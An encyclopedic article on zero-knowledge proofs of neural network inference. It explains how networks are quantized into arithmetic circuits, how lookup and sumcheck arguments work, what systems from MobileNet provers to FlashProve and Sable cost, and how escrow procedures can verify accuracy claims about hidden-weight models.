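# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference

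## What a proof of inference states, and how a network is put into it

A zero-knowledge proof of neural network inference is a short piece of data that accompanies one output of a network. Inference means running a trained network on an input. Anyone who checks the proof can confirm that the output came from a particular set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves, without seeing those weights. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, as *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* recounts. Their use in machine learning is usually called zkML, which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides into proofs of training, of test scores and of inference. The prover, who makes the proof, is nearly always the company that runs the model. The verifier, who checks it, may be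 a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

Most people use large models through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns only an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving answers from commercial language models, lists changes a provider could secretly make to save money: swap in a smaller model, store the weights at lower precision, skip layers, cut the context short, or return a cached answer to a similar earlier request. Users couldn't detect these changes from the text if the provider made them rarely enough.

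In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for model substitution among "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models through routes they do not document. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested directly (45.83 percent) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to crafted queries with the answers of known models. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent on a medical benchmark through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers. These results are fairly damning for the resellers, but they are not evidence against the companies that build the models. A fingerprint match also only makes it likely that a given model is behind an endpoint.

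Better tests of this sort probably will not be enough to catch dishonest providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no universally applicable software method let users catch a provider determined to cheat. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word can reveal even a small change in precision, but this requires a reference copy of the model, which customers of a closed model do not have. A proof of inference replaces the reference copy with a published fingerprint of the weights.

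### The statement

Write x for the input, y for the output, w for the weights and f for the architecture, meaning the sequence of layers and their sizes. Running the network is then y = f(x; w). Before anyone sends a query, the provider publishes a commitment c = H(w). Here H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string in such a way that nobody can find two different inputs with the same string. The commitment ties the provider to one exact set of weights without showing them. The proof then establishes this:

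> The prover knows weights w such that H(w) = c and f(x; w) = y.

The verifier sees x, y, c and f. Only w is secret.

The proof must show that the prover knows a matching w, because a proof only that one exists would show almost nothing. A hash is far shorter than a set of weights, so enormous numbers of weight sets share any given hash, even though nobody can find two that do. For nearly any y, some matching w therefore probably exists. *Proof systems*, from the documentation of the cryptocurrency project Zcash, distinguishes soundness from knowledge soundness. Soundness rules out proofs of statements for which no valid secret exists. Knowledge soundness requires that the prover actually had the secret, which cryptographers define precisely with an "extractor", a procedure that could compute the secret from the exact steps the prover takes to make the proof.

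Completeness means that a prover who ran the network correctly can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness, in the everyday sense that covers both of the ideas above, means that a prover with limited computing power cannot, except with negligible probability, pass off a false statement as true. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a soundness failure for inference as the check passing even though y differs from the true output on x and w. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a system that proves language model inference layer by layer, bounds the soundness error for a 32-layer model at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The bound holds only as long as the discrete logarithm problem stays hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it.

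Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the public values give away. Succinctness means the proof is far smaller than the computation. Proofs for the image classifiers described below take between 5,952 and 7,552 bytes. Non-interactivity means the prover works alone and sends one file. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges. In a non-interactive one, the prover derives the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, and it cannot manipulate the results to its advantage. A court or a second auditor can check the same file years later without the provider's cooperation. A zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and non-interactive is called a zkSNARK.

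The secret need not be the weights. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the work that first brought such proofs to realistic image models, distinguish three settings:

| Setting | What the verifier sees besides the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden input, public weights | The weights and a hash of the input | A person proves that a public model matched their face, and keeps the photograph |
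| Public input, hidden weights | The input and a hash of the weights | A customer checks a prediction from a proprietary model |
| Both hidden | Two hashes | An auditor checks a proprietary model's output on private records |

"Hidden" always means hidden from the verifier. The prover sees everything because it has to run the network, and Wang states that the provider still reads the customer's prompt unencrypted. A customer who wants to hide the prompt from the provider needs other tools, such as encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

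The architecture usually stays public too. A verifier needs a verification key, which comes from the description of the computation. In *ZKML* (2024), a later system from Kang's group, the provider must reveal the architecture but not the weights. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that this is much of a burden, because many openly published models share similar designs. A company that regards its architecture as a trade secret may disagree, and Song's design is meant to hide the architecture as well.

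### What the statement does not cover

The statement is an equation between numbers. If a network labels a husky as a wolf, the provider can give a valid proof that it did so. The equation does not cover whether the output is true, the model is safe or the weights are any good, so a network with a hidden backdoor would pass every check. Wang puts poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool the model and the verification of training outside the system's scope.

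The commitment lets the verifier check only that the weights are the ones the provider committed to. A provider who committed to a cheap model at the start can keep producing valid proofs for it. To show that the committed model is the one that scored well on tests, or the one a regulator examined, somebody has to link those facts to the same commitment. A proof by itself also doesn't show when it was made. Zcash warns that a party can replay an old proof, or one that somebody else made, so a protocol built on top has to prevent this, for instance by having the customer add a fresh random number to each request.

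Zero knowledge covers only the proof, so the outputs can still reveal information about the network. A customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that did this to commercial-style language services. The circuit of Kang and colleagues returns the network's raw score for every class, so that the prover can skip the final step of turning scores into probabilities. A full set of scores gives an imitator more information than a single label would.

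### From a network to a grid of numbers

Kang and colleagues built their proofs for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier designed for phones, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Nearly all the computation in such a network is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. This suits proof systems, which take arithmetic circuits rather than programs. An arithmetic circuit is a computation rewritten as polynomial equations over a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 up to, but not including, a 254-bit prime, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at the prime.

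The authors used Halo2, a general-purpose proof system from Zcash. It lays the circuit out as a grid in which each cell holds one element of the field, as Zcash's *PLONKish Arithmetization* describes. The prover fills in the grid, and the proof shows that the filled grid obeys a set of public rules. One kind of rule is a gate, a polynomial that must equal zero on each row. With columns a, b and c, for example, the gate a·b − c = 0 forces c to be the product of a and b. An extra column q of zeros and ones switches the gate off on rows where q is 0, since q·(a·b − c) = 0 always holds there. Equality constraints force two distant cells to hold the same value, which is how the output of one layer becomes the input of the next. Lookup constraints force the entries of a row to appear together in a fixed table.

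Networks normally compute in floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation, which fits the grid badly. To add two floating-point numbers, a machine lines up their exponents, adds, rounds and shifts the result back. Each step depends on the size of a number or on its individual bits, and finite-field arithmetic defines neither. A circuit can imitate these steps bit by bit, but it becomes impractically large. Small integers can be represented directly as field elements, with −n stored as the prime minus n. Sums that fit in 32 bits are far too small to wrap around a 254-bit prime.

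So the first step is quantization, the replacement of floating-point numbers by small integers. Kang and colleagues did not have to invent a method. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, had developed one at Google so that phones could run networks without floating-point hardware, and TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for small devices, adopted it. An 8-bit integer q stands for the real number

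r = S·(q − Z),

where S is the scale, a positive real number, and Z is the zero point, the integer that stands for exactly zero. All the weights of a layer share one pair (S, Z), and all its inputs share another. Suppose that inputs have scale S₁ and zero point Z₁, weights have S₂ and Z₂, and outputs have S₃ and Z₃. Substituting into an ordinary sum of products and solving for the output integer gives

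q₃ = Z₃ + M · Σ (q₁ − Z₁)(q₂ − Z₂), with M = S₁S₂/S₃.

Every value in this formula is an integer except M, which Jacob and colleagues always found to be between 0 and 1. The machine computes the sum in a 32-bit accumulator, multiplies it by M, rounds, and clamps the result to the range 0 to 255.

Quantization changes a network's outputs slightly, so a provider who serves customers in floating point but makes proofs in integers is proving something about a different version of the network from the one customers use. Song objects to most zkML systems on this ground, arguing that the two versions drift apart over long texts and may choose different words when two candidates are nearly tied, which leaves an honest provider with no valid proof to offer. The objection is much weaker for MobileNet, which already runs in integers on phones. It is fairly strong for large language models, unless the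 provider agrees to serve the integer version.

M is still a real number, so Kang and colleagues replace each scale factor with a fraction a/b, where a and b are whole numbers. They chose low-precision fractions, which slightly reduce accuracy, to get what they call a dramatic gain in speed for the prover and verifier.

Two gates then do all the linear work. The dot-product gate takes a fixed number N of inputs and weights on one row and enforces

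c = Σ (xⱼ − z)·wⱼ,

with z the zero point of the inputs. The addition gate enforces c = Σ xⱼ. A sum with fewer than N terms uses the same gate with the spare weights set to zero. A longer one spreads over several rows, and equality constraints carry the partial sums to an addition gate. The dot-product gate could do the adding as well, with every weight set to one, but a separate addition gate needs only half as many cells. Between them the two gates cover convolutions, fully connected layers and the shortcut links that add an earlier layer's output to a later one.

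What remains is rescaling and the non-linear step. MobileNet uses a clipped ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and caps large ones. In integers the two operations combine into

ClipAndScale(c, a; b) = clip(⌊c·a/b⌋, 0, 255),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Polynomials cope badly with this. Division in a finite field is exact, so 73 divided by 4 is not 18 and a bit. It is the one element that gives 73 when multiplied by 4, and that element is a gigantic number with no visible relation to 18. Chen and colleagues check a rounded division by having the prover supply a quotient and a remainder: 73 = 18·4 + 1, together with a separate check that the remainder is smaller than 4. The clipping has its own difficulty, because a circuit can only find the sign of a number by taking it apart into bits. For a number of b bits this takes b + 2 cells per ReLU.

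A lookup table avoids most of this. The table lists the correct output for every possible input, computed once, and the circuit only has to show that each input-output pair appears in it. Each ReLU then takes two cells. For b-bit inputs, the table has at least 2ᵇ rows. Chen and colleagues note that this would be wasteful for a single ReLU, but an image network performs so many that the table soon saves more work than it adds.

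Every layer has its own scale, so a naive design would need a separate lookup table for each. Kang and colleagues avoid this by using the same denominator b for all layers. The numerator a still varies, but multiplying by a is ordinary arithmetic. A custom gate then divides by b, and the lookup table pairs each divided value with its clipped output. Because b never changes, the whole network can use the same division gate and table. The software that translates TensorFlow Lite models into circuits also reuses gates, creating a new one only when the existing ones have no free rows left.

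Finally, the circuit that runs the network also computes a hash of the weights in its cells and makes the result public. This hash is the commitment, and computing it in the same circuit prevents the prover from hashing one set of weights and running another. Common hash functions shuffle bits, which takes many constraints in a circuit; by Wang's count, each use of SHA-256 takes about 25,000. Kang and colleagues use Poseidon, a hash function built from field arithmetic, but hashing the weights still takes roughly as much computation as proving the inference. Their best-known result, a proof for a model with 79.2 percent top-5 accuracy (the right label is among the network's five best guesses), leaves the hash out. They included it only for the smallest version, which reaches 59.1 percent. Without a commitment, a proof shows only that the prover knows some weights that produce the output,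 and anyone can find such weights for almost any output by working backwards.

### One neuron by hand

Take a single unit with three inputs, 130, 125 and 140, and a zero point of 128. Its weights are 3, −2 and 5, with their own zero point already subtracted. The dot-product gate requires

c = (130 − 128)·3 + (125 − 128)·(−2) + (140 − 128)·5 = 6 + 6 + 60 = 72.

Let the scale be 1/4, so a = 1 and b = 4, and let the output's zero point be 0. Then 72/4 = 18, which lies between 0 and 255, so the output is 18. It does no harm here to fold the division and the clipping into one table, a few of whose rows look like this:

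| Sum | Output |
|---|---|
| −7 | 0 |
| 71 | 17 |
| 72 | 18 |
| 73 | 18 |
| 76 | 19 |
| 1,100 | 255 |

Now suppose that the prover claims 19. The grid would have to contain the pair (72, 19), and the table has no such row.

The lookup argument turns that absence into a failed proof. Zcash's *Lookup argument* sets out the mechanism. A random challenge first combines the two entries of each pair into a single number. The prover then supplies a rearranged copy A′ of the column of claimed pairs and a rearranged copy S′ of the table, with equal entries in A′ standing next to one another. On the first row the two copies must agree. On every later row i,

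(A′ᵢ − S′ᵢ)·(A′ᵢ − A′ᵢ₋₁) = 0,

so each claimed pair must equal either the table entry beside it or the claimed pair just above it. Consider the place where (72, 19) first appears in A′. The pair above it is different, so it must equal the table entry beside it, and no table entry is (72, 19). The prover cannot smuggle the missing row into S′ either. A separate check confirms that the copies contain exactly the original entries, using random challenges fixed only after the prover has committed to the columns.

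The prover could instead leave the table alone and change the sum from 72 to 76, since the table does contain the row (76, 19). The dot-product gate then fails, because the products still add up to 72. If the prover also changes the first weight from 3 to 5, the products become 10 + 6 + 60 = 76. The gate now holds and the unit does output 19, but the weights in the grid no longer hash to the published commitment. Changing the second input from 125 to 123 would also bring the sum to 76. If that input belongs to the public image, the verifier has the true value. If it comes from an earlier layer, an equality constraint ties it to that layer's output, so the prover would have to falsify that output too, and so on back to the image. A full network repeats this unit millions of times, with the same few gates and the same table.

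### What was new in 2022

Earlier systems had proved inference only on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), whose images are about 30 pixels on a side. Kang and colleagues used MobileNet images of up to 224 pixels on a side. Some of the earlier systems used older general-purpose proof systems, in which every constraint is one multiplication and there are no tables, so they had to break the input to each ReLU into bits. Others designed special protocols for convolutions and matrix products based on sumcheck, an interactive method that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one point.

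Kang and colleagues argued that a modern off-the-shelf proof system could handle a carefully translated network without the old restrictions or special protocols. They were right about image models. The translation has lasted better than the choice of proof system. *Certified but Private* (2026) still quantizes a network into a finite field and handles its non-linear functions with lookups, and Wang uses tables of 65,536 entries for the exponentials and smooth activation functions of language models. The fastest provers for language models, however, went back to sumcheck.

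A verifier also has the most reason to inspect the translation. The proof system guarantees that the grid obeys its rules, but it cannot guarantee that the rules describe the intended network. If the software that writes the circuit omits a constraint, a prover can put any value in the unconstrained cell and the proof will still pass. Chen and colleagues call this a major concern for all zkSNARKs and do not formally prove their own circuits correct. An auditor who receives a verification key therefore also needs the circuit's source code and someone who can read that code.

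## What proofs cost, from small image models to large language models

Proofs of inference have five separate drawbacks. The provider has to do one-time work, such as preparing the keys for an architecture or computing the commitment to the weights, and then spend time generating a proof for each request. The verifier needs time to check the proof, as well as bandwidth and storage for it. Users may get slightly worse answers because the network has to run in integers. Developers usually summarise these drawbacks as proving overhead, the time needed to make a proof divided by the time needed to run the model on the same tokens (words or pieces of words), but this ratio only measures the proving time for each request.

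### Image models in 2022

Kang and colleagues measured three versions of MobileNet on a large rented Amazon server:

| Image width | Top-5 accuracy | Setup | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 pixels | 59.1% | 93.9 s | 163.2 s | 0.74 s | 6,528 bytes |
| 224 pixels | 75.7% | 937.7 s | 1,530.7 s | 6.32 s | 7,552 bytes |
| 192 pixels (wider network) | 79.2% | 1,341.2 s | 2,457.5 s | 10.27 s | 5,952 bytes |

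The setup depends only on the architecture, so a provider can retrain the model without repeating it. Proving is the slow step, taking 41 minutes for one photograph with the most accurate version of the model. The proofs stay tiny as the network grows, but verification time rose about 14-fold from the smallest model to the largest, nearly as much as proving time.

These runs left out the weight commitment, which roughly doubles the work. With it included, 600 proofs for the smallest model cost $99.93, or about 17 cents per image for proving and checking.

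Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier systems, so they estimated minimum times from published results on smaller networks. For a model comparable to their own smallest, vCNN would have needed at least 172,800 seconds. The closest competitor, zkCNN, which was built on sumcheck, would have needed at least 1,597 seconds.

### Why later provers are faster

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The prover has to lay out all of them in the grid in a design like that of Kang and colleagues. Sumcheck lets the prover multiply the matrices once, in the ordinary way, and then prove the result correct with far less work.

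Suppose the prover claims that C = AB. Random challenges supply one set of coefficients for rows and another for columns. Multiplying the rows of A by the first set and adding them gives a vector a. Multiplying the columns of B by the second set and adding them gives a vector b. Applying both sets to C gives a single number, s. If C is correct, then s = Σ aₖbₖ, and if even one entry of C is wrong, this equation almost certainly fails. Collapsing the three matrices takes about 50 million multiplications, after which the prover only has to prove a single sum of 4,096 products.

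A sum of four products shows how the rest works. Let a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (2, 1, 3, 2), and number the entries with two bits, x₁ and x₂. The polynomials a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and b(x₁, x₂) = 2 + x₁ − x₂ give the right entry for each pair of bits and are also defined at every other point. The prover claims that the products of matching entries in a and b add up to 21.

1. The prover adds up the products over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as a variable X, and sends g₁(X) = 4 + 9X + 4X². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 4 + 17 = 21, then picks a random number, say 5. The claim is now about g₁(5) = 149.
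2. The prover sets x₁ = 5 and sends g₂(Y) = 77 − 4Y − Y². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 77 + 72 = 149 and picks another number, say 3. The claim is now about g₂(3) = 56.
3. Only one product is left to check: a(5, 3) · b(5, 3) = 14 · 4 = 56.

A prover who falsely claimed a sum of 22 would have to send a false g₁. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so after a random challenge from a large field, the prover will almost always have another false claim to prove in the next round. A sum of 4,096 products needs only 12 rounds. In a network, the final value of b comes from the committed weights, and the final value of a comes from the previous layer's output. The proof therefore starts at the model's answer and works back through the layers to the prompt.

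Language models also need softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and normalization, which rescales each layer's values. Provers still handle these with lookup tables, but the lookups have become cheaper. The argument in Halo2 requires rearranged copies of the claimed entries and of the table. A newer method called LogUp compares two sums of fractions at a random point X:

Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ).

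Here the aᵢ are the claimed entries, the tⱼ are the table's entries, and mⱼ is the number of times tⱼ occurs among the claims. The method requires no sorting, and the prover uses a protocol based on sumcheck to prove both sums.

The fields have shrunk too. Kang and colleagues used a 254-bit prime, while *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime, whose elements fit into one machine word that a GPU can multiply directly. The random challenges come from a larger extension of the field, so a lucky guess stays very unlikely. But numbers can now wrap around. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, which is close to the prime, so every step needs a proven bound on the size of its values. LogUp has a similar problem. If a prover looks up an illegal entry a exactly p times in a field with p elements, the entry contributes p/(X − a) to the sum, which equals zero, so it goes undetected.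 A *Sable* proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, far more than p, so Solberg splits them into 726 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

Finally, a prover can wait until the model has finished its reply. The model writes one token at a time, but a prover that has the whole text can process all its positions at once and combine many requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a recent prover handles 17.41 tokens per second with one request at a time and 111.23 with 24 at once.

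### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024 zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups and a special protocol for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. It proved inference for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. In 2025 zkGPT proved inference for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

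Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, objected that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token and that zkLLM covered only some components of inference. Their system covers every token of a reply. It starts from the finished output and proves that it is correct, which avoids encoding the whole token-by-token generation in a circuit. DeepProve handled about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and its proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

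Two systems published in November 2026 handled much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. FlashProve's proving work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters each token uses, not the full 400 billion.

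Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a data-centre GPU, proves about 110 tokens a second, using about 290 GB of ordinary memory to hold the weights. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The client also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

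The rate of 110 tokens a second counts the tokens that pass through the model, up to 1,024 per request. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only whether the single output token after the window is the one the model considers most likely, called the greedy choice. The prover has to process the whole window because that choice depends on all of it. A batch of 24 requests takes about 223 seconds and so yields 24 checked tokens, roughly one every nine seconds. Checking a 300-token reply this way would take 300 proofs, about 46 minutes of GPU time and 5.6 GB of data. One checked token is fairly weak evidence about a whole reply, since a cheaper substitute model would pick the same next token at many positions.

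FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than requiring the greedy choice. It does not check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes, but it covers only the shortened reply.

Sable covers these cases. One proof includes every generated token, the stopping rule and, if the provider samples, the random choices, which must follow from a seed the provider did not choose. Solberg ran Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on a single RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Proving one sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. That is less than half the price of a proof for the smallest MobileNet in 2022, although the MobileNet proof was zero-knowledge. Proving four such sequences together took 253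 seconds, less than four times as long, because they share the work on the weights and tables. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, took 398 seconds because attention work grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence twice as long did not fit in the GPU's memory.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, so they can't be used to check a model with secret weights, which is the main use of a proof of inference. Each proof reveals a few new values from an encoded copy of the weights, and about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for open models. Wrapping each proof in a second one could hide the weights and shrink the file, but Solberg has built only parts of this second proof.

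| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B (about 17B active) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest input proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output checked, by default | One greedy token | The whole reply, including sampling |
| Reported overhead | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 135 to 346 MiB |
| Verification on one core or thread | 21 s | 19 to 40 s |
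| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

### Comparing the figures

The two overheads in this table have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is the more efficient prover. FlashProve's developers compared it with vLLM, a widely used and heavily optimised serving program, and Song notes that the comparison is with prefill, the fast phase in which a model reads its prompt. Solberg compared Sable with a purpose-built engine that serves the integer version of the model. Sable's overhead is about 90 times when the baseline is SGLang, another optimised program, running the model in 8-bit floating point, which is close to FlashProve's upper figure.

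Solberg's reported overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model, depends heavily on the baseline. For 4,096 tokens it is 17 times, which is low mostly because the integer engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token. The same proof takes 41 times as long as prefill alone.

Dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens gives a measure that doesn't depend on a slow baseline. zkLLM takes 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, or 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B, which is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds, counting only active parameters.

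Part of the gain over zkLLM comes from hardware, because Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. zkLLM also hides the weights, which takes time, while Sable fixes every rounding step exactly, which zkLLM does not. FlashProve's figure includes zero knowledge, but its inputs are short, so attention takes little computation. Counting active parameters can also mislead. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable takes 3.36 to 6.27 picoseconds per active parameter, partly because it must still handle the commitment to all 30 billion weights. The figures support a large improvement since 2024, probably more than tenfold, but they don't show which of the two new systems is faster.

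Checking can take far less computation when the weights are public. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the server computes the large matrix products, while the client does everything else and checks the server's results with sparse random tests. The server does almost no extra work. A laptop can receive checked output from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens a second, whereas FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove one token on its own. But the client has to take part in the computation, and the method needs tables that anyone can compute from the public weights, so it doesn't help a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

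### The accuracy lost to integers

Solberg measured how often the integer version's greedy choice differs from the original's on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Solberg also tested both versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's developers reported only how often the greedy choices differ, on two sets of text.

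| Model | Greedy token differs | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 13.7% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Sable) | 17.6% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Sable) | 11.3% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 6.8% and 9.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Qwen2.5-32B's choice of token changes at one position in seven, but the share of tokens it predicts correctly on the same text falls only from 62.0 to 60.4 percent, so many of the changed choices are about as good as the originals. The loss is still larger than with ordinary compression. An 8-bit floating-point version of the model, of the kind providers already serve, differs from the original at 4.5 percent of positions and loses 0.2 points on each test.

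Solberg traced a little over a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. Using 12-bit numbers would remove that part of the gap but multiply proving time by an estimated 1.3 at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 at 16,384.

Rounding can also change a model's style. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational, step-by-step manner, compared with 92 for the original. Test results for a proved model should therefore come from the integer version.

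A provider that wants to be able to prove any reply later has to use the integer version for every reply, including those nobody ever checks. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's engine produced 212.9 tokens a second from start to finish, against 365.7 for the 8-bit floating-point model in SGLang. At those speeds, the provider would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to serve the same customers, not counting the hardware needed to make proofs. Better-tuned software might close some of this gap.

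Song proposes avoiding the integer version. The provider serves the model in floating point as usual and records the intermediate values. After replying, it proves that a random sample of the computation is correct to within normal rounding error. This limits how much computation a provider can skip, but at the default setting it could still skip just under half on every reply and pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even with a weaker security setting than the default, so the method does not yet save computation in practice.

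## Checking a claim about a model whose weights are hidden

Customers and auditors usually want to know not only which weights produced an answer, but also how accurate the model is or whether it treats men and women alike. They mostly have to trust the developer's claims about accuracy and fairness. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that developers write their own performance reports, and that outside auditors often rely on documents the developer has selected. Proofs of inference can remove the need for this trust, but only within a procedure that specifies who chooses the test data, who commits to what, and in which order. Kang and colleagues designed three such procedures.

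### Checking accuracy before a purchase

Suppose a provider claims that its model reaches a certain accuracy, and a customer wants to check this before buying. Let N be the number of test examples, E the cost of obtaining one labelled example, Z the cost of one proof and P the cost of running the model once. The procedure assumes that E > Z > P.

1. The provider commits to the architecture and the weights. The customer commits to a test set by publishing a hash of it.
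2. Each side deposits 2NE with an escrow service, a program that holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules. Each side also pays the service a small fee.
3. The customer sends the test set. The provider can run the model on it privately and then continue or withdraw. A provider who withdraws receives NP from the customer's deposit.
4. A provider who continues sends the model's output for every example, with proofs.
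5. The customer works out the accuracy. If it meets the target, the customer pays 2NZ. If not, the provider forfeits 2NE to the customer.

The commitments prevent the provider from changing the model after seeing the questions, and the customer from changing the questions after seeing the commitment. If the procedure runs to the end, the accuracy figure is correct whether or not anyone behaved rationally. The money is meant to attract honest participants and deter dishonest ones.

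A dishonest customer could send wrongly labelled examples to collect the provider's deposit, so the provider is allowed to withdraw in step 3. But a provider with a bad model could keep withdrawing and collect NP each time. Kang and colleagues therefore require a stake of 1,000 times the cost of the examples a provider can inspect before deciding. They also advise customers to avoid providers who withdraw from more than 1 percent of checks. A provider could improve its record with fake customers, but a fee of NP/99 makes 99 fake checks cost 2NP, twice what one withdrawal earns. This calculation leaves out the value of the test set, which the provider keeps and which may well be worth more than the payment.

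The limit on withdrawals also keeps the checks statistically valid. A model that falls well short of its target might still pass one check in twenty by luck, and a provider who could withdraw freely would keep trying until the model passed.

The procedure assumes that an escrow service exists, that everyone acts to make money, that nobody accepts a loss to hurt someone else, and that nobody goes silent halfway. Kang and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a longer version. The provider first sees only a random part of the test set, and withdrawing after that costs the full deposit. A higher fee forces a malicious provider to spend 99 times what the customer loses, and anyone who stops responding forfeits money. But for 600 examples, the provider's stake is at least $100,000 at 2022 proving costs, because each example must cost more than a proof. The procedure therefore suits the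 sale of an expensive model much better than everyday purchases.

### Contesting predictions

Once the customer has checked the model's accuracy, the provider can serve predictions without proofs, as long as the customer can demand some proofs later. The two trade in rounds of K predictions.

1. The customer deposits 2KZ and the provider deposits βKZ, where the two sides agree on a β of at least 2.
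2. The customer gives the escrow service hashes of the K inputs and sends the inputs to the provider, who checks that they match.
3. The provider returns its predictions. The customer gives the escrow service a hash of the inputs and predictions together.
4. Before the round ends, the customer may contest any K₁ of the predictions.
5. The provider must prove the contested predictions. If it succeeds, the customer pays 2K₁Z, twice what the proofs cost. If it fails, the customer receives the provider's whole deposit.

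A customer who cannot spot false predictions can contest predictions at random. The customer loses 2Z if a contested prediction was correct and wins βKZ if it was false. With K = 1,000 and β = 2, this is profitable on average when more than about one prediction in 1,000 is false.

The deposits are large here too, compared with the price of predictions. At the 2022 cost of about 17 cents a proof, each side would lock up about $333 per round, while Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 predictions from its commercial image service. In the steps as written, only the customer submits the hash of the predictions, so a dishonest customer could submit a hash of altered predictions and then contest them. To prevent this, the provider would need to sign its predictions or check the hash.

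### Retrieving documents

In the third procedure, the prover owns documents rather than a model. A court may order a company to hand over every document relevant to a lawsuit, or a journalist may request government records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The requester expresses the criterion for selecting documents as a classifier, and a judge approves it.

1. The responder commits to the documents by publishing a hash of each one.
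2. The requester sends the classifier to the responder.
3. The responder runs it on every document, proves each result against the published hashes, and hands over the documents that match.

The responder commits to its documents before seeing the classifier, so it cannot alter them to avoid a match. The requester learns nothing about the content of non-matching documents except that they don't match.

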